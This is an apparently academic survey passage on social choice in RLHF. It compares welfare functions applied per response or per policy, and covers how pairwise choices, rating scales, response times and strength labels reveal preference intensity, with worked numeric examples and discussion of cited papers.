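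Weighting people by how much they have at stake makes sense only if their ratings don't already reflect it. If differences in ratings are truly comparable between people, a response that matters greatly to someone changes their rating a lot, and an extra weight would count the stakes twice. But people who answer on a scale from 1 to 10 tend to use most of it, whether the subject is a recipe or their own illness. A fixed scale therefore hides differences in stakes, and a weight could restore them. To set that weight, the developer would have to make the interpersonal comparison directly, using evidence from outside the ratings about who is affected and how badly. Asking people how much is at stake for them would give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

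## Applying the welfare function to each response or to the whole policy

RLCHF applies W to people's predicted ratings of a single response, and reinforcement learning then maximises the average of those scores. Several other methods work in the opposite order. They first average each person's ratings over everything the policy might write, and then apply W to the averages. With E for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, the two objectives are

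response level: E[W(r_1(x, y), …, r_N(x, y))]

policy level: W(E[r_1(x, y)], …, E[r_N(x, y)]).

If W is the mean, the two are always equal, because the order of averaging over people and responses doesn't matter. With the minimum or the geometric mean, the policy-level value is at least as high for any policy and usually higher, because a person's good responses can make up for their bad ones before W combines rewards across people.

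Suppose two people rate three possible responses to a prompt as a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10) and c = (4, 4), and the welfare function is the minimum. At the response level, a and b score 0 and c scores 4, so the best policy always gives c, which is worth 4 to each person. At the policy level, giving a half the time and b half the time is worth 5 to each person in expectation. Replacing a share s of that mix with c lowers both averages to 5 − s, so the best policy never gives c. Using the mean instead gives the same score, 5, to a, b and every mixture of the two, including the even mix and a policy that always gives a, which is worth 0 to the second person.

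The conflict would disappear if c were (6, 6), because both versions of the minimum would select it. When a language model can write one answer that satisfies both people, the order of averaging matters little.

### Whether a fair lottery makes an outcome fairer

If the ratings are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, both people prefer the even mix of a and b to c, since each expects 5 instead of 4. The response-level minimum still selects c. It satisfies the expected-utility axioms for society, because it ranks policies by the average of a fixed score. The policy-level minimum ranks the mix above c, as both people do, but violates one of those axioms, independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. Here a and b both score 0, yet a coin toss between them scores 5. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum satisfies both the axioms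 and Pareto indifference.

Peter Diamond criticized the independence axiom in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's article. In his example, society can either give a benefit to the first of two people or toss a coin to decide which of them gets it. Harsanyi's premises imply that these options are equally good if it doesn't matter which person benefits. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

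A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the toss, like the outright gift, leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. Moreover, if tossing is better than giving the benefit to the first person, it is still better after that person has won the toss, so society should keep tossing until the second person wins. The same argument then applies to the second person. Diamond's supporters can reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that a sensible ranking takes this history into account. Harsanyi's defenders can accept this by including how the benefit was allocated in the description of each outcome. Losing a fair draw is better than being passed over, and if people's utilities reflect the difference, the sum will too.

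This last reply doesn't work for RLCHF. The individual preference model ψ takes as input a prompt, a response and a description of a person, but not the other responses the policy could have produced, so its predicted rating cannot depend on whether the draw was fair. If developers want the fairness of the procedure to count, they have to include it in the policy-level objective.

The value of a lottery also depends on how often people face it. A person who reads a hundred answers from the even mix gets about fifty of each kind, so their average reward is close to 5. Someone who asks a single question about chest pain gets either 10 or 0. The policy-level average seems easier to defend for frequent, low-stakes questions, and the response-level score for cases where one bad answer can do serious harm.

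Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the options in a collective choice could be probability distributions over responses. They argue that any single answer to a controversial question omits considerations on one side, so always giving the same answer may be unfair. However, they warn that evaluators may find it hard to compare distributions, and their social rating scores one response at a time.

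Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a model's randomness as a form of compromise. They consider a protocol that picks one person at random for each query and answers as that person would. They prove that a single model can match everyone's expected welfare under this protocol, exactly or as closely as one likes, when each choice is between two responses and utilities are linear in a fixed set of response features. But this lottery can miss a good compromise. If c were (9, 9), the person drawn would still choose a or b, and each person would average 5 instead of 9.

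### Why the size of the reward matters

Two versions of W can rank all responses identically and still train different policies. In the closed form from the first section, each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·ϱ). (Many papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty, which makes this factor e^(ϱ/β).) Adding a constant to ϱ doesn't change the policy, but multiplying ϱ by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it. The sum and the mean over 1,000 simulated evaluators rank responses identically, but switching from the mean to the sum has the same effect as multiplying β by 1,000. At β = 1, a gap of 0.01 between two responses' means has almost no effect on their relative odds, while the corresponding gap of 10 in the sum multiplies those odds by about 22,000.

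A developer can correct for a constant factor by adjusting β, but a logarithm is harder to correct for. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, the geometric means of y1, y2 and y3 are 5.66, 6.14 and 5. If the three responses start out equally probable and the reward is the geometric mean, y2 makes up 52% of the optimal policy's responses at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. If the reward is the logarithm of the geometric mean, y2 makes up 37% at β = 1 and 64% at β = 10.

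The difference is greatest near zero. The geometric mean of a = (10, 0) is 0, and at β = 1 the optimal policy still produces response a about 2% of the time if a, b and c start out equally probable. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so using the logarithm rules out a and b at every value of β. Readers therefore can't tell what a model will learn to do if its developer publishes only a ranking of responses or only the name of a welfare function.

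Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also merge people's rewards for each response before averaging. They give two versions of the Kolm–Pollak rule, with α below zero for an aversion to inequality:

(1/α) · log(mean of e^(α·r_i)) and (1/α) · (mean of e^(α·r_i) − 1).

They say the two versions have the same optimal policy because the logarithm is an increasing function. This is true when the policy can put all its probability on the best response, which their objective allows because it has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, β = 1, α = −1 and equal starting probabilities, c makes up 93% of responses with the logarithm and 45% without it.

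This problem is milder at the policy level. Among all policies at a given KL distance from the starting model, the one with the highest W also has the highest log W. Taking the logarithm can therefore change how far training moves the policy from the starting model, but not which policy is best at a given distance.

### Methods that average over the policy first

RLCHF can score a response in isolation, but under a policy-level method the score depends on what else the policy produces. In the example with a, b and c, producing b more often raises welfare when the policy gives a too often and lowers it when the policy already gives b too often. Policy-level training therefore has to track every person's average rating and adjust the weights on their ratings as the averages change. For Nash welfare, the weight on each person's ratings is proportional to 1 divided by that person's current average.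 For the minimum, all the weight goes to the person with the lowest average.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built an early method of this kind. It maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Each round of training computes every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. To learn the reward models without feature vectors, the method starts with a chosen number of models, assigns each evaluator to the one that best predicts that evaluator's choices, refits the models, and repeats. To show why pooling is inadequate, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on what a group loses when one pooled reward replaces its own. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

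MaxMin-RLHF still needs a common zero for the groups' reward models, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine. Without one, the algorithm might treat a group as the worst off in every round merely because its reward model gives lower scores throughout.

In one of the paper's experiments, 80% of the simulated evaluators prefer positive film reviews and 20% prefer short ones. A single review can be both positive and short, so success in this setting is weak evidence of success in cases where treating people equally requires alternating between responses.

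Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study a more general version mathematically. Each comparison comes from an identified "party", which can be one person or a group. Their method estimates a reward function for each party, averages each party's reward over prompts and responses, and combines these averages across parties using the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum. The method is deliberately pessimistic and evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards that the data still allow. For Nash welfare, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party, if the data cover the relevant responses and the parties' rewards share a simple linear structure.

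Zhong and colleagues add a constant C_0 to every reward to keep the geometric mean positive. They acknowledge that the size of C_0, which the comparisons cannot determine, can change which policy is best. In the example with a, b and c, a policy that always gives a beats one that always gives c whenever C_0 is above 8.

Their guarantees for these welfare functions compare only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. In their motivating example, half the population rates responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half rates them at 0, ½ and 1. They conclude that Nash or egalitarian welfare selects B as the compromise. But if the policy could randomise, an even mix of A and C would also give both halves ½ on average and tie with B. A deterministic policy can still give one half's favourite on some prompts and the other half's on others.

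*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the computation needed to fit several reward models and run reinforcement learning on them. It proposes mixing preferences after training instead. Zhong and colleagues also mention a 2025 projection method by Xiong and Singh that reduces the computation needed to optimise nonlinear welfare functions. Wojtowicz and colleagues return to maximising the mean, but let a designer set a floor for each person's average welfare over the queries that the deployed model receives. If the designer sets the floor as high as everyone can reach at once, the method maximises the policy-level minimum.

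Averaging each person's predicted rewards across responses before taking the minimum has an advantage when the people are simulated. A single wrong prediction can determine the minimum for one response. At the policy level, random errors in the predictions for each person largely cancel out before people are compared, although errors that always go in the same direction remain.

### People who lose on every prompt

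A response-level reward does not depend on how well each person does on other prompts. Suppose that two kinds of prompt are equally common. Every available response to the first kind is worth (9, 1) to two people. The second kind has two possible responses, p = (7, 5) and q = (4, 7). The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all higher for p when applied to each response separately. Choosing p leaves the second person worse off than the first on both kinds of prompt, with an average of 3 against 8. Choosing q changes the averages to 6.5 for the first person and 4 for the second, so the policy-level minimum is higher with q. Policy-level Nash welfare is also higher with q, because 6.5 × 4 = 26 is more than 8 × 3 = 24. The policy-level mean is still higher with p.

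This kind of compensation is only possible if there are prompts on which the person who is behind can gain. It also assumes that those gains make up for losses on other prompts, but a better poem may not make up for worse medical advice. Each person's average rating covers the prompts that all users send, so if the second person only sends prompts of the first kind, they count as compensated even though they never receive a better answer. A developer could average each person's ratings over only the prompts that affect that person, but would need to know which prompts those are.

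The result also depends on the baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare as the gain over choosing at random between two options. This removes the arbitrary zero point, but it also leaves out disadvantages that no response could avoid. In the example, the first kind of prompt would add nothing to either person's total. A floor of zero, meaning that nobody may do worse than under random choice, would then lead to an even mix of p and q, however badly the second person did on the first kind of prompt.

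RLCHF could provide some compensation while keeping its response-level reward. In the example, a weighted mean that counts the second person more than 1.5 times as much as the first selects q. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, the best policy under individual floors always maximises a weighted mean that gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. A developer could therefore train with the ordinary mean, check which simulated people do badly across all prompts, raise their weights and train again. The weights would depend on the mix of prompts used for the check, so the developer would need to revise them when that mix changed.

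## What pairwise choices reveal about how strongly a person prefers

The examples so far took each person's ratings as given, but most training data for reward models contain only choices between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the only evidence of how strongly a person prefers one response is how often they choose against their usual preference. If they never do, their choices reveal only a ranking. The best-fitting gap between the scores of any two responses is then infinite, so in practice the size of the gap depends on the length of training or a penalty on large scores.

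### One person's scores

Suppose person i has a utility u_i(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and picks y over y′ with probability

σ(η_i · (u_i(x, y) − u_i(x, y′))).

The number η_i measures consistency. At η_i = 0 the person picks at random, and at high values the person nearly always picks the response with the higher utility. With unlimited choices from this person, a Bradley–Terry model can match these probabilities exactly, and the scores that do so are

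s_i(x, y) = η_i · u_i(x, y) + c_i(x),

where c_i(x) can be any number. It may differ from prompt to prompt because evaluators compare two responses to the same prompt.

The factor η_i gives consistent people more weight when their learned rewards are summed. Suppose a careful evaluator with η = 2 prefers y to y′ by 1, and a hurried one with η = 0.5 prefers y′ to y by 2. Total utility is higher for y′. But the careful evaluator picks y 88% of the time and the hurried one picks y′ only 73% of the time, so the learned reward gaps are 2 and 1, and their sum favours y. This could be defended for questions of fact, since consistency may be a sign of competence. For questions of taste, it means that careful evaluators have more influence than hurried ones.

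Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even infinitely many pairwise choices cannot separate how consistently a person chooses from the difference in utility between the options, because choice probabilities depend only on the product of the two.

The constant c_i(x) does not affect how responses rank by mean reward, but it can affect how they rank by the Nash product or the minimum, which depend on where each person's zero is. Pairwise choices do not determine that zero. In RLCHF one network predicts everybody's ratings, so the constant becomes c(x, f). The training loss depends only on differences within a prompt, so it does not determine the constant's value. A developer who takes the minimum over these outputs may be protecting whichever simulated person got the lowest constant from the network's random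 starting weights.

Even for one person, the ratio of two gaps depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. If someone picks p over q 60% of the time and r over s 99% of the time, the logistic function implies that the second gap is about 11 times as large as the first. With normally distributed errors, which many economists use instead, it is about 9 times as large.

### Putting people's scores on one scale

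A developer can try to remove η_i and c_i(x) by rescaling the learned scores, or can collect data other than choices. Each method treats some quantity as equal across people.

| Method | What it treats as equal across people | What becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale to a 0–1 range | the gap between each person's best and worst response | each person's worst response |
| Rescale to equal variance | the spread of each person's scores | the average response, if the developer also centres the scores |
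| Fixed reference response | how good that response is for each person | the reference response |
| Anchored rating scale | what the labels on the scale mean | whatever the label for zero describes |
| Willingness to trade | the value of what people give up | nothing |

The first two methods need no new data and eliminate η_i. Like a fixed rating scale, they also hide real differences in how much people have at stake. The usual defence is the same as for one person, one vote, namely that nobody should gain influence by having intense preferences or appearing to have them.

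Equal range and equal variance can still give people very different weights. Suppose one person objects to a single response out of 100 and is indifferent among the other 99, while a second person likes 50 of them and dislikes the other 50, all equally. If each person's rewards range from 0 to 1, the gap between a good and a bad response is 1 for both. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the gap is about 10 for the first person and 2 for the second. Equal variance therefore gives the first person's one objection about five times the weight of each of the second person's fifty. That seems right if the response contains a slur, but a trivial objection, such as a dislike of semicolons, would get the same extra weight.

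Both results depend on the set of responses, as the earlier example of removing y3 showed for the range. They also depend on whether the developer rescales each prompt separately. Someone's scores might differ by 0.2 across answers about pasta and by 8 across answers about abortion. Rescaling each prompt separately treats the two subjects as equally important to that person. Using one factor for all of a person's prompts, such as one based on the average variance within a prompt, keeps the 40-to-1 ratio between the subjects and assumes only that people care equally overall.

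A weaker convention requires only that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. Halpern and colleagues use it, together with a single η for all evaluators, when they state how much welfare a policy trained on choices can lose. Under it, a person who barely cares may have rewards between 0.50 and 0.52. The convention limits how much each person can count but doesn't determine how much they do count, so it can't be used to compute W.

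A reference response fixes the zero of each person's utility scale but not its unit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes an "outside option" with a utility of 0 for every user, a common device in economics. For a chatbot, this might be a refusal to answer. That makes the ethical assumption that a refusal leaves everyone equally well off, which is doubtful when some users can ask a doctor instead and others can't.

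Anchored scales attach descriptions to the numbers, for example 0 for "no better than no answer" and 10 for "could not be more useful to me". People may still interpret those descriptions differently. One way to correct for this is to have everyone rate the same few standard responses, then adjust each person's scale until those ratings agree. This assumes that people are equally satisfied with the standard responses and differ only in how they use numbers. That assumption is plausible for an answer with an arithmetic mistake but not for an answer about religion, so the standard responses have to come from subjects on which people agree.

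A developer could measure how strongly evaluators prefer a response by what they would give up for it, rather than by how they describe their preference. An evaluator could say how many extra seconds they would wait, or how much money they would pay, for a better response. If they actually have to give up what they offer, exaggerating would leave them worse off. But a rich person will offer more pounds for the same improvement, so adding up the offers gives the rich more weight. Time is more equally distributed than money, though a nurse between shifts may value a minute more than a pensioner does. A developer could also give everyone 100 points to spread across prompts. Like rescaling, this fixes each person's total influence, but it lets people decide where to use it.

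### People with the same features who disagree

So far each person had a separate score. RLCHF fits one score for each feature vector, and people with identical features can want opposite things. Suppose 30% of such a group prefer y to y′ by 4 and 70% prefer y′ to y by 1. The average person prefers y by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. With η = 1 for everyone, the share of choices for y is

0.3 · σ(4) + 0.7 · σ(−1) ≈ 0.295 + 0.188 = 48.3%,

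and the fitted gap is ln(0.483/0.517), about −0.07. Training on these choices gets the sign wrong. More consistent evaluators make the error worse:

| Consistency η | True average gap, times η | Share choosing y | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 52.9% | +0.11 |
| 1 | +0.50 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| 2 | +1.00 | 38.3% | −0.48 |

The function σ, which links utility gaps to choice rates, is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out further away. When people choose rather randomly, a preference four times as strong moves the choice rate almost four times as far. When they choose consistently, strong and moderate preferences lead to nearly the same choices, and the result approaches a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that unless σ is linear, two populations can produce identical choice rates and differ in average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous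 Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices.

The error has no upper limit. Aouad and colleagues use the same proportions, 70% with a gap of 1 and 30% with a large gap in the other direction, and let the large gap grow. In the example above, raising the minority's gap from 4 to 400 raises the average gap in favor of y from 0.5 to 119.3, but the share choosing y only rises from 48.3% to 48.8%. The majority group's choices of y′ alone make up more than half of all choices, so y′ wins however large the minority's gap is.

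Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much each person counts in a pooled fit. If utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted preferences are proportional to a weighted average of individual preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two responses. Someone who chooses one way 73% of the time has a variance of 0.20 on that comparison, and someone who does so 98% of the time has a variance of 0.02. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, the most decided people have no influence on training. This looks too strong, because the weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a preference but also multiplies that preference, so a decided person's contribution levels off instead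 of vanishing. In the example, the minority keeps its 30% of the choices but cannot exceed that share.

This is the reverse of the bias in separate scores. When each person has their own model, greater consistency increases that person's weight without limit, whereas a consistent person's influence in a pooled group is limited. RLCHF lies between the two, and the more its features distinguish people, the closer it comes to separate scores. Adding a question to the sign-in form can therefore change who has influence, even if the welfare function and the sample stay the same.

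The welfare function can't correct the group score. Suppose everyone in the group rates y′ at 5, so that y is worth 9 to the minority and 4 to the majority. Applied to these individual ratings, the mean and geometric mean rank y higher (5.5 and 5.10 against 5), while the minimum ranks y′ higher (5 against 4). But even if the developer somehow knows the zero, ψ gives every simulated person with these features the same scores, 4.93 for y and 5 for y′, so all three formulas rank y′ higher. They can still respond to inequality between groups, but they treat each group as if its members agreed.

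One remedy is to have ψ predict a distribution of ratings for each feature vector and draw a separate rating from it for each simulated person. In the example, about 30% of the draws for y would be 9 and the rest 4, and W would work as intended. This requires training data that show how preferences vary among people with the same features.

### One answer per person or several

A single choice from each person does not show how strongly they prefer one response to another. As with the 60–40 split in the first section, an even split can come from general indifference or from two firmly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, but Nash welfare favours the first because its geometric mean is 2 and the second's is 1.73. The choice rate is 50%, so it does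 not favour either response.

Asking each person twice distinguishes an indifferent population from a divided one. Suppose two comparisons both test whether people like blunt answers. If everyone is indifferent, a person's two answers agree half the time. If the population consists of two opposing camps, each with a reward gap of 4, the two answers agree 96% of the time. The developer only has to record which answers came from the same person.

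Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove theorems based on this idea in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and each person by a list θ of the weights the person gives those numbers. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its numbers. They assume that people always choose the response with the higher utility, and that the developer can find two responses whose embeddings differ in any given direction.

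Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest mean. The developer asks each person about a random pair, subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, and averages these differences across people. For any one person, the components that don't point along θ cancel out by symmetry over the random pairs. The population average is therefore the mean θ times a known constant.

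This does not contradict the finding that anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward, because Ge and colleagues give every θ the same length, 1. Rankings carry no information about length, so they fix it by assumption. Each person then contributes equally, and the method recovers the mean of preferences that have already been made equal in strength. If the embeddings spread equally in all directions, the method is the same as the equal-variance method. If the two camps in the 30–70 example want exactly opposite things, the mean favors what the 70% want, because unit length makes both camps' preferences equally strong.

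One comparison per person is not enough to determine how widely preferences vary. Ge and colleagues show this with a population in which half the people have weights close to some θ and the other half have weights close to −θ. Every comparison splits 50–50 whatever θ is, and every response has a mean utility of about zero. But some responses give everyone a utility near zero, while others please one half and upset the other. A developer who wants to maximise mean utility minus a penalty for its standard deviation needs to distinguish these two kinds of response.

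Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of θ, including its spread. The moments of a distribution on the unit sphere, which are averages of products of the components of θ, determine the distribution. Single comparisons determine the averages of products with an odd number of factors. Any product with an even number of factors splits into two products that each have an odd number, so pairs of answers from the same person determine its average. The proof assumes an unlimited number of people, and estimating the higher moments takes more people than estimating the mean. Ge and colleagues report that the results for several comparisons per person extend to noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

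In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) assume Bradley–Terry choices. According to Halpern and colleagues, they also find that one comparison per person is not enough to determine which of two responses an egalitarian should prefer, but that richer answers from each person identify the distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions.

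Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's utilities for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each response and a correlation for each pair. They prove that best-of-three choices identify the distribution, whereas pairwise choices leave infinitely many possible. The third response helps reveal which tastes go together. Suppose every pair of three responses splits 50–50. If the utilities are independent and equally spread, each response is best for a third of the people. If the first two are near-copies, so that whoever likes one likes the other, the third is best for half the people and the first two for a quarter each.

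These results provide much of what W needs, but they leave each person's zero undetermined, even with best-of-three choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge this and fix the zero and the overall scale by convention. In the model of Ge and colleagues, the zero comes from the assumption that utility is a weighted sum with no personal constant added. The "entire distribution" therefore covers how people's preferences between responses differ, but not who is badly off under every response, which the minimum also depends on.

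*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a further ambiguity, which arises when evaluators must pick one of two responses. They may split because their preferences lastingly differ, because some have no preference and pick anyway, or both. Letting them answer "tie" helps separate these cases. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses the Davidson model, which adds a tie to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. With its tie parameter set to 1, indifferent people report a tie a third of the time, and people whose rewards for the two responses differ by 4 do so 12% of the time. One answer per person would then distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one, provided everyone is equally ready to call a tie.

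### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person keeps a running tally of evidence for one response against the other. The tally starts at zero and moves at an average speed v, the utility difference, plus random noise. The person chooses the first response if the tally reaches b and the second if it reaches −b. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with consistency 2b. People with a higher threshold b are more consistent because they wait for more evidence.

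Response times can separate threshold from utility. With threshold b = 1 and utility v = 2, a person chooses the preferred response 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. With b = 2 and v = 1, the choice rate is the same, but the average time is 1.93. An indifferent population and one divided into two strongly opposed camps both split their choices evenly, but with b = 1 the indifferent population takes 1 unit on average, about twice as long as the divided one.

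From this, Echenique and colleagues estimate the population's average utility difference. They weight each choice according to how fast it was. For very fast choices, the weight is close to b/t, where b is the distance to the threshold and t is the time taken. They first estimate b from the distribution of response times. They prove that their estimate of the average utility difference approaches the true value as the number of people grows, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. In the 30–70 example, the minority's quick choices would outweigh the majority's slow ones.

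The proof requires everyone to share the same threshold b. It also requires the same amount of noise in everyone's tally, because time and choice together only reveal v relative to that noise. Otherwise, a fluent reader with clear impressions would appear to have strong preferences, and a person reading in a second language would appear indifferent. Chatbot responses make this worse because a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the evaluator cares about it. An extension of the model accounts for time that people don't spend deciding, but the time spent reading a page of text is hard to separate from the time spent judging it.

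The test on real data is encouraging, but its setting differs greatly from RLHF. In 13,793 decisions, 98 people chose between a smaller amount of money today and 10 units of money after a delay of between one day and one year. Echenique and colleagues fitted preferences for each person separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With choices alone, the estimate stayed about 6.5 degrees off. Adding response times brought it within about 3.6 degrees at 5,000 decisions. Both estimates are close, which is unsurprising with only two features, amount and delay. More importantly, the target was an average of Bradley–Terry fits, so it already gave more weight to people who chose consistently. Matching it more closely therefore doesn't show that response times measure how much people care on a common scale. Echenique and colleagues note that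 standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, though doing so would take almost no effort.

### Asking how strong a preference is

The most direct way to learn how strongly people prefer a response is to ask them whether it is slightly or much better. Ge and colleagues observe that many preference datasets already include such answers, and that people find them easier to give than exact utilities. In their model, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences for almost any threshold of "strong", so a graded question can replace a second comparison. But the threshold has to be the same for everyone, and every θ still has length 1, so comparisons between people now depend on everyone meaning the same thing by "strongly".

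Developers can build strength labels into training in two main ways, both of which the NVIDIA project HelpSteer2-Preference studied, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). With a label m, the loss for a comparison becomes either

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m) or −m · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The first version requires a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The second counts a strong preference as if several people had expressed it. Suppose the minority in the 30–70 example always labels its choices 3 and the majority always labels its own 1. Under the second version, y's weighted share of the choices rises from 48% to 67%, and the fitted gap changes from −0.07 to +0.71, which has the right sign but the wrong size. If the majority also labels all its choices 3, the labels cancel out and the original error returns,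 so everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

A developer could instead let training estimate a separate scale for each comparison or person, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* shows that differences in response length can change the fitted scale even when preference strength stays the same. The paper also does not interpret that scale as a measure of evaluators' noise, because people may disagree over an ambiguous task or for legitimate reasons.

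RLCHF can also elicit strength of preference directly, through an optional model φ that converts written comments into numbers. A comment such as "useless, and it could have hurt somebody" gives more information about strength than a click does. Polite understatement is still a problem, though. Repeated comparisons could show whether each person's words are consistent with their choices, but not whether one person's "not ideal" is as strong an objection as another's "appalling".

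## Alternatives that avoid averaging individual ratings

The welfare functions discussed so far need ratings on a common scale, which pairwise choices don't supply. Other methods work from the choices alone, or limit how far one person's report can move the result. An example with four possible responses to a prompt shows what they give up:

| Share of people | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
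| 51% | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 49% | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The means are 5.1, 4.9, 8 and 7, so averaging selects C. If everyone rated C at 3 and D at 2 instead, each group would still rank the responses in the same order, but A would have the highest mean. A method that uses only people's preferences between responses has to treat the two cases alike. In later uses of this example, people always choose the response they rate higher.

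### Pooled choices and the Borda count

A pooled reward model that can give every response its own score ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. The Borda score of y is the probability that a random evaluator prefers y to a random response z from those used in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If P(y over z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, training minimises the average over pairs of

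−P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y over z)] = Borda(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo gave this equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

In the example, A beats a random other response 51% of the time. C does so 67% of the time, because everyone prefers it to D, 51% prefer it to B and 49% prefer it to A. The pooled model therefore ranks C first, although A would win a majority vote against each of the others. The best argument for pooling is that, without needing names, features or a common scale, it tends to favour a response that most people accept over one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics of the Borda count object that it also favours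 bland responses over distinctive ones.

However, C leads only because the developer included D in the comparisons. Without D, A would score 51% and C would score 50%. A language model can produce any number of variants of one answer, so the pooled reward partly reflects which variants the developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives each response less weight the more near-copies it has. To use it, the developer must define how similar two responses are. The winner also changes if the developer reduces the choices on each pair to a single majority label before training, as many developers do. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

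The proof assumes that each response's score can be set independently, whereas real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters. Unanimity can fail under that restriction. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward linear in a response's features can rank y′ above y although every evaluator prefers y, because fitting the other comparisons reduces the loss more. If each person's reward ranks the pair correctly, the average of those rewards does too, since an average of positive gaps is positive.

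RLCHF only partly avoids the Borda count. When ψ is trained on choices, it has to give each response one score for all evaluators with the same features, so the theorem applies within each such group. When members of a group disagree, their shared scores still depend on which responses the developer compared.

### How much welfare choices alone can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility any policy could reach by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can miss half of the achievable average utility. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone makes Bradley–Terry choices with the same consistency η.

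As Halpern and colleagues state the result, a pooled reward model without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η when η is large, and at most of order η². The upper bound exists because choice rates carry some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Only the curvature of σ distorts these rates, so Gölz and colleagues enclose σ between two straight lines, which limits how misleading the rates can be.

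They also prove that no method can get below about η/2 if each person gives only one comparison. For example, in a population with η = 10, suppose about 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group practically always chooses a, and the rest choose against it only 52.5% of the time, so choices between any two responses split 50–50. The average utility of a is 0.048, five times that of any other response, but the anonymous choices don't distinguish a from the others, so with many responses to choose from, a method would find it only by luck.

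The size of η depends on how reliably people choose. If someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 99% of the time, η is ln 99, or about 4.6. The exact lower bound, (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)), is about 2.3.

Gölz and colleagues show that when the policy has to stay close to its starting model, the distortion from pooling can grow exponentially with η. If the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η. These are worst cases, and a population whose members have preferences of similar strength may lose very little.

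### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the pooled data but change the loss. Ordinary training fits the model to how often people choose y over y′. Their sign estimator counts only whether the model ranks each pair as the evaluator did, so its scores agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible, with more weight on pairs with larger majorities.

This recovers the order of average utilities if people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. If the average gap between y and y′ is zero, then for everyone who leans towards y, somebody else leans equally far towards y′, so the choices split evenly. Raising the average gap in y's favour raises everyone's probability of choosing y, so a majority chooses y exactly when y has the higher average utility. The assumption holds in a model economists use routinely, in which tastes are normally distributed, but ordinary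 training can be biased even in that case.

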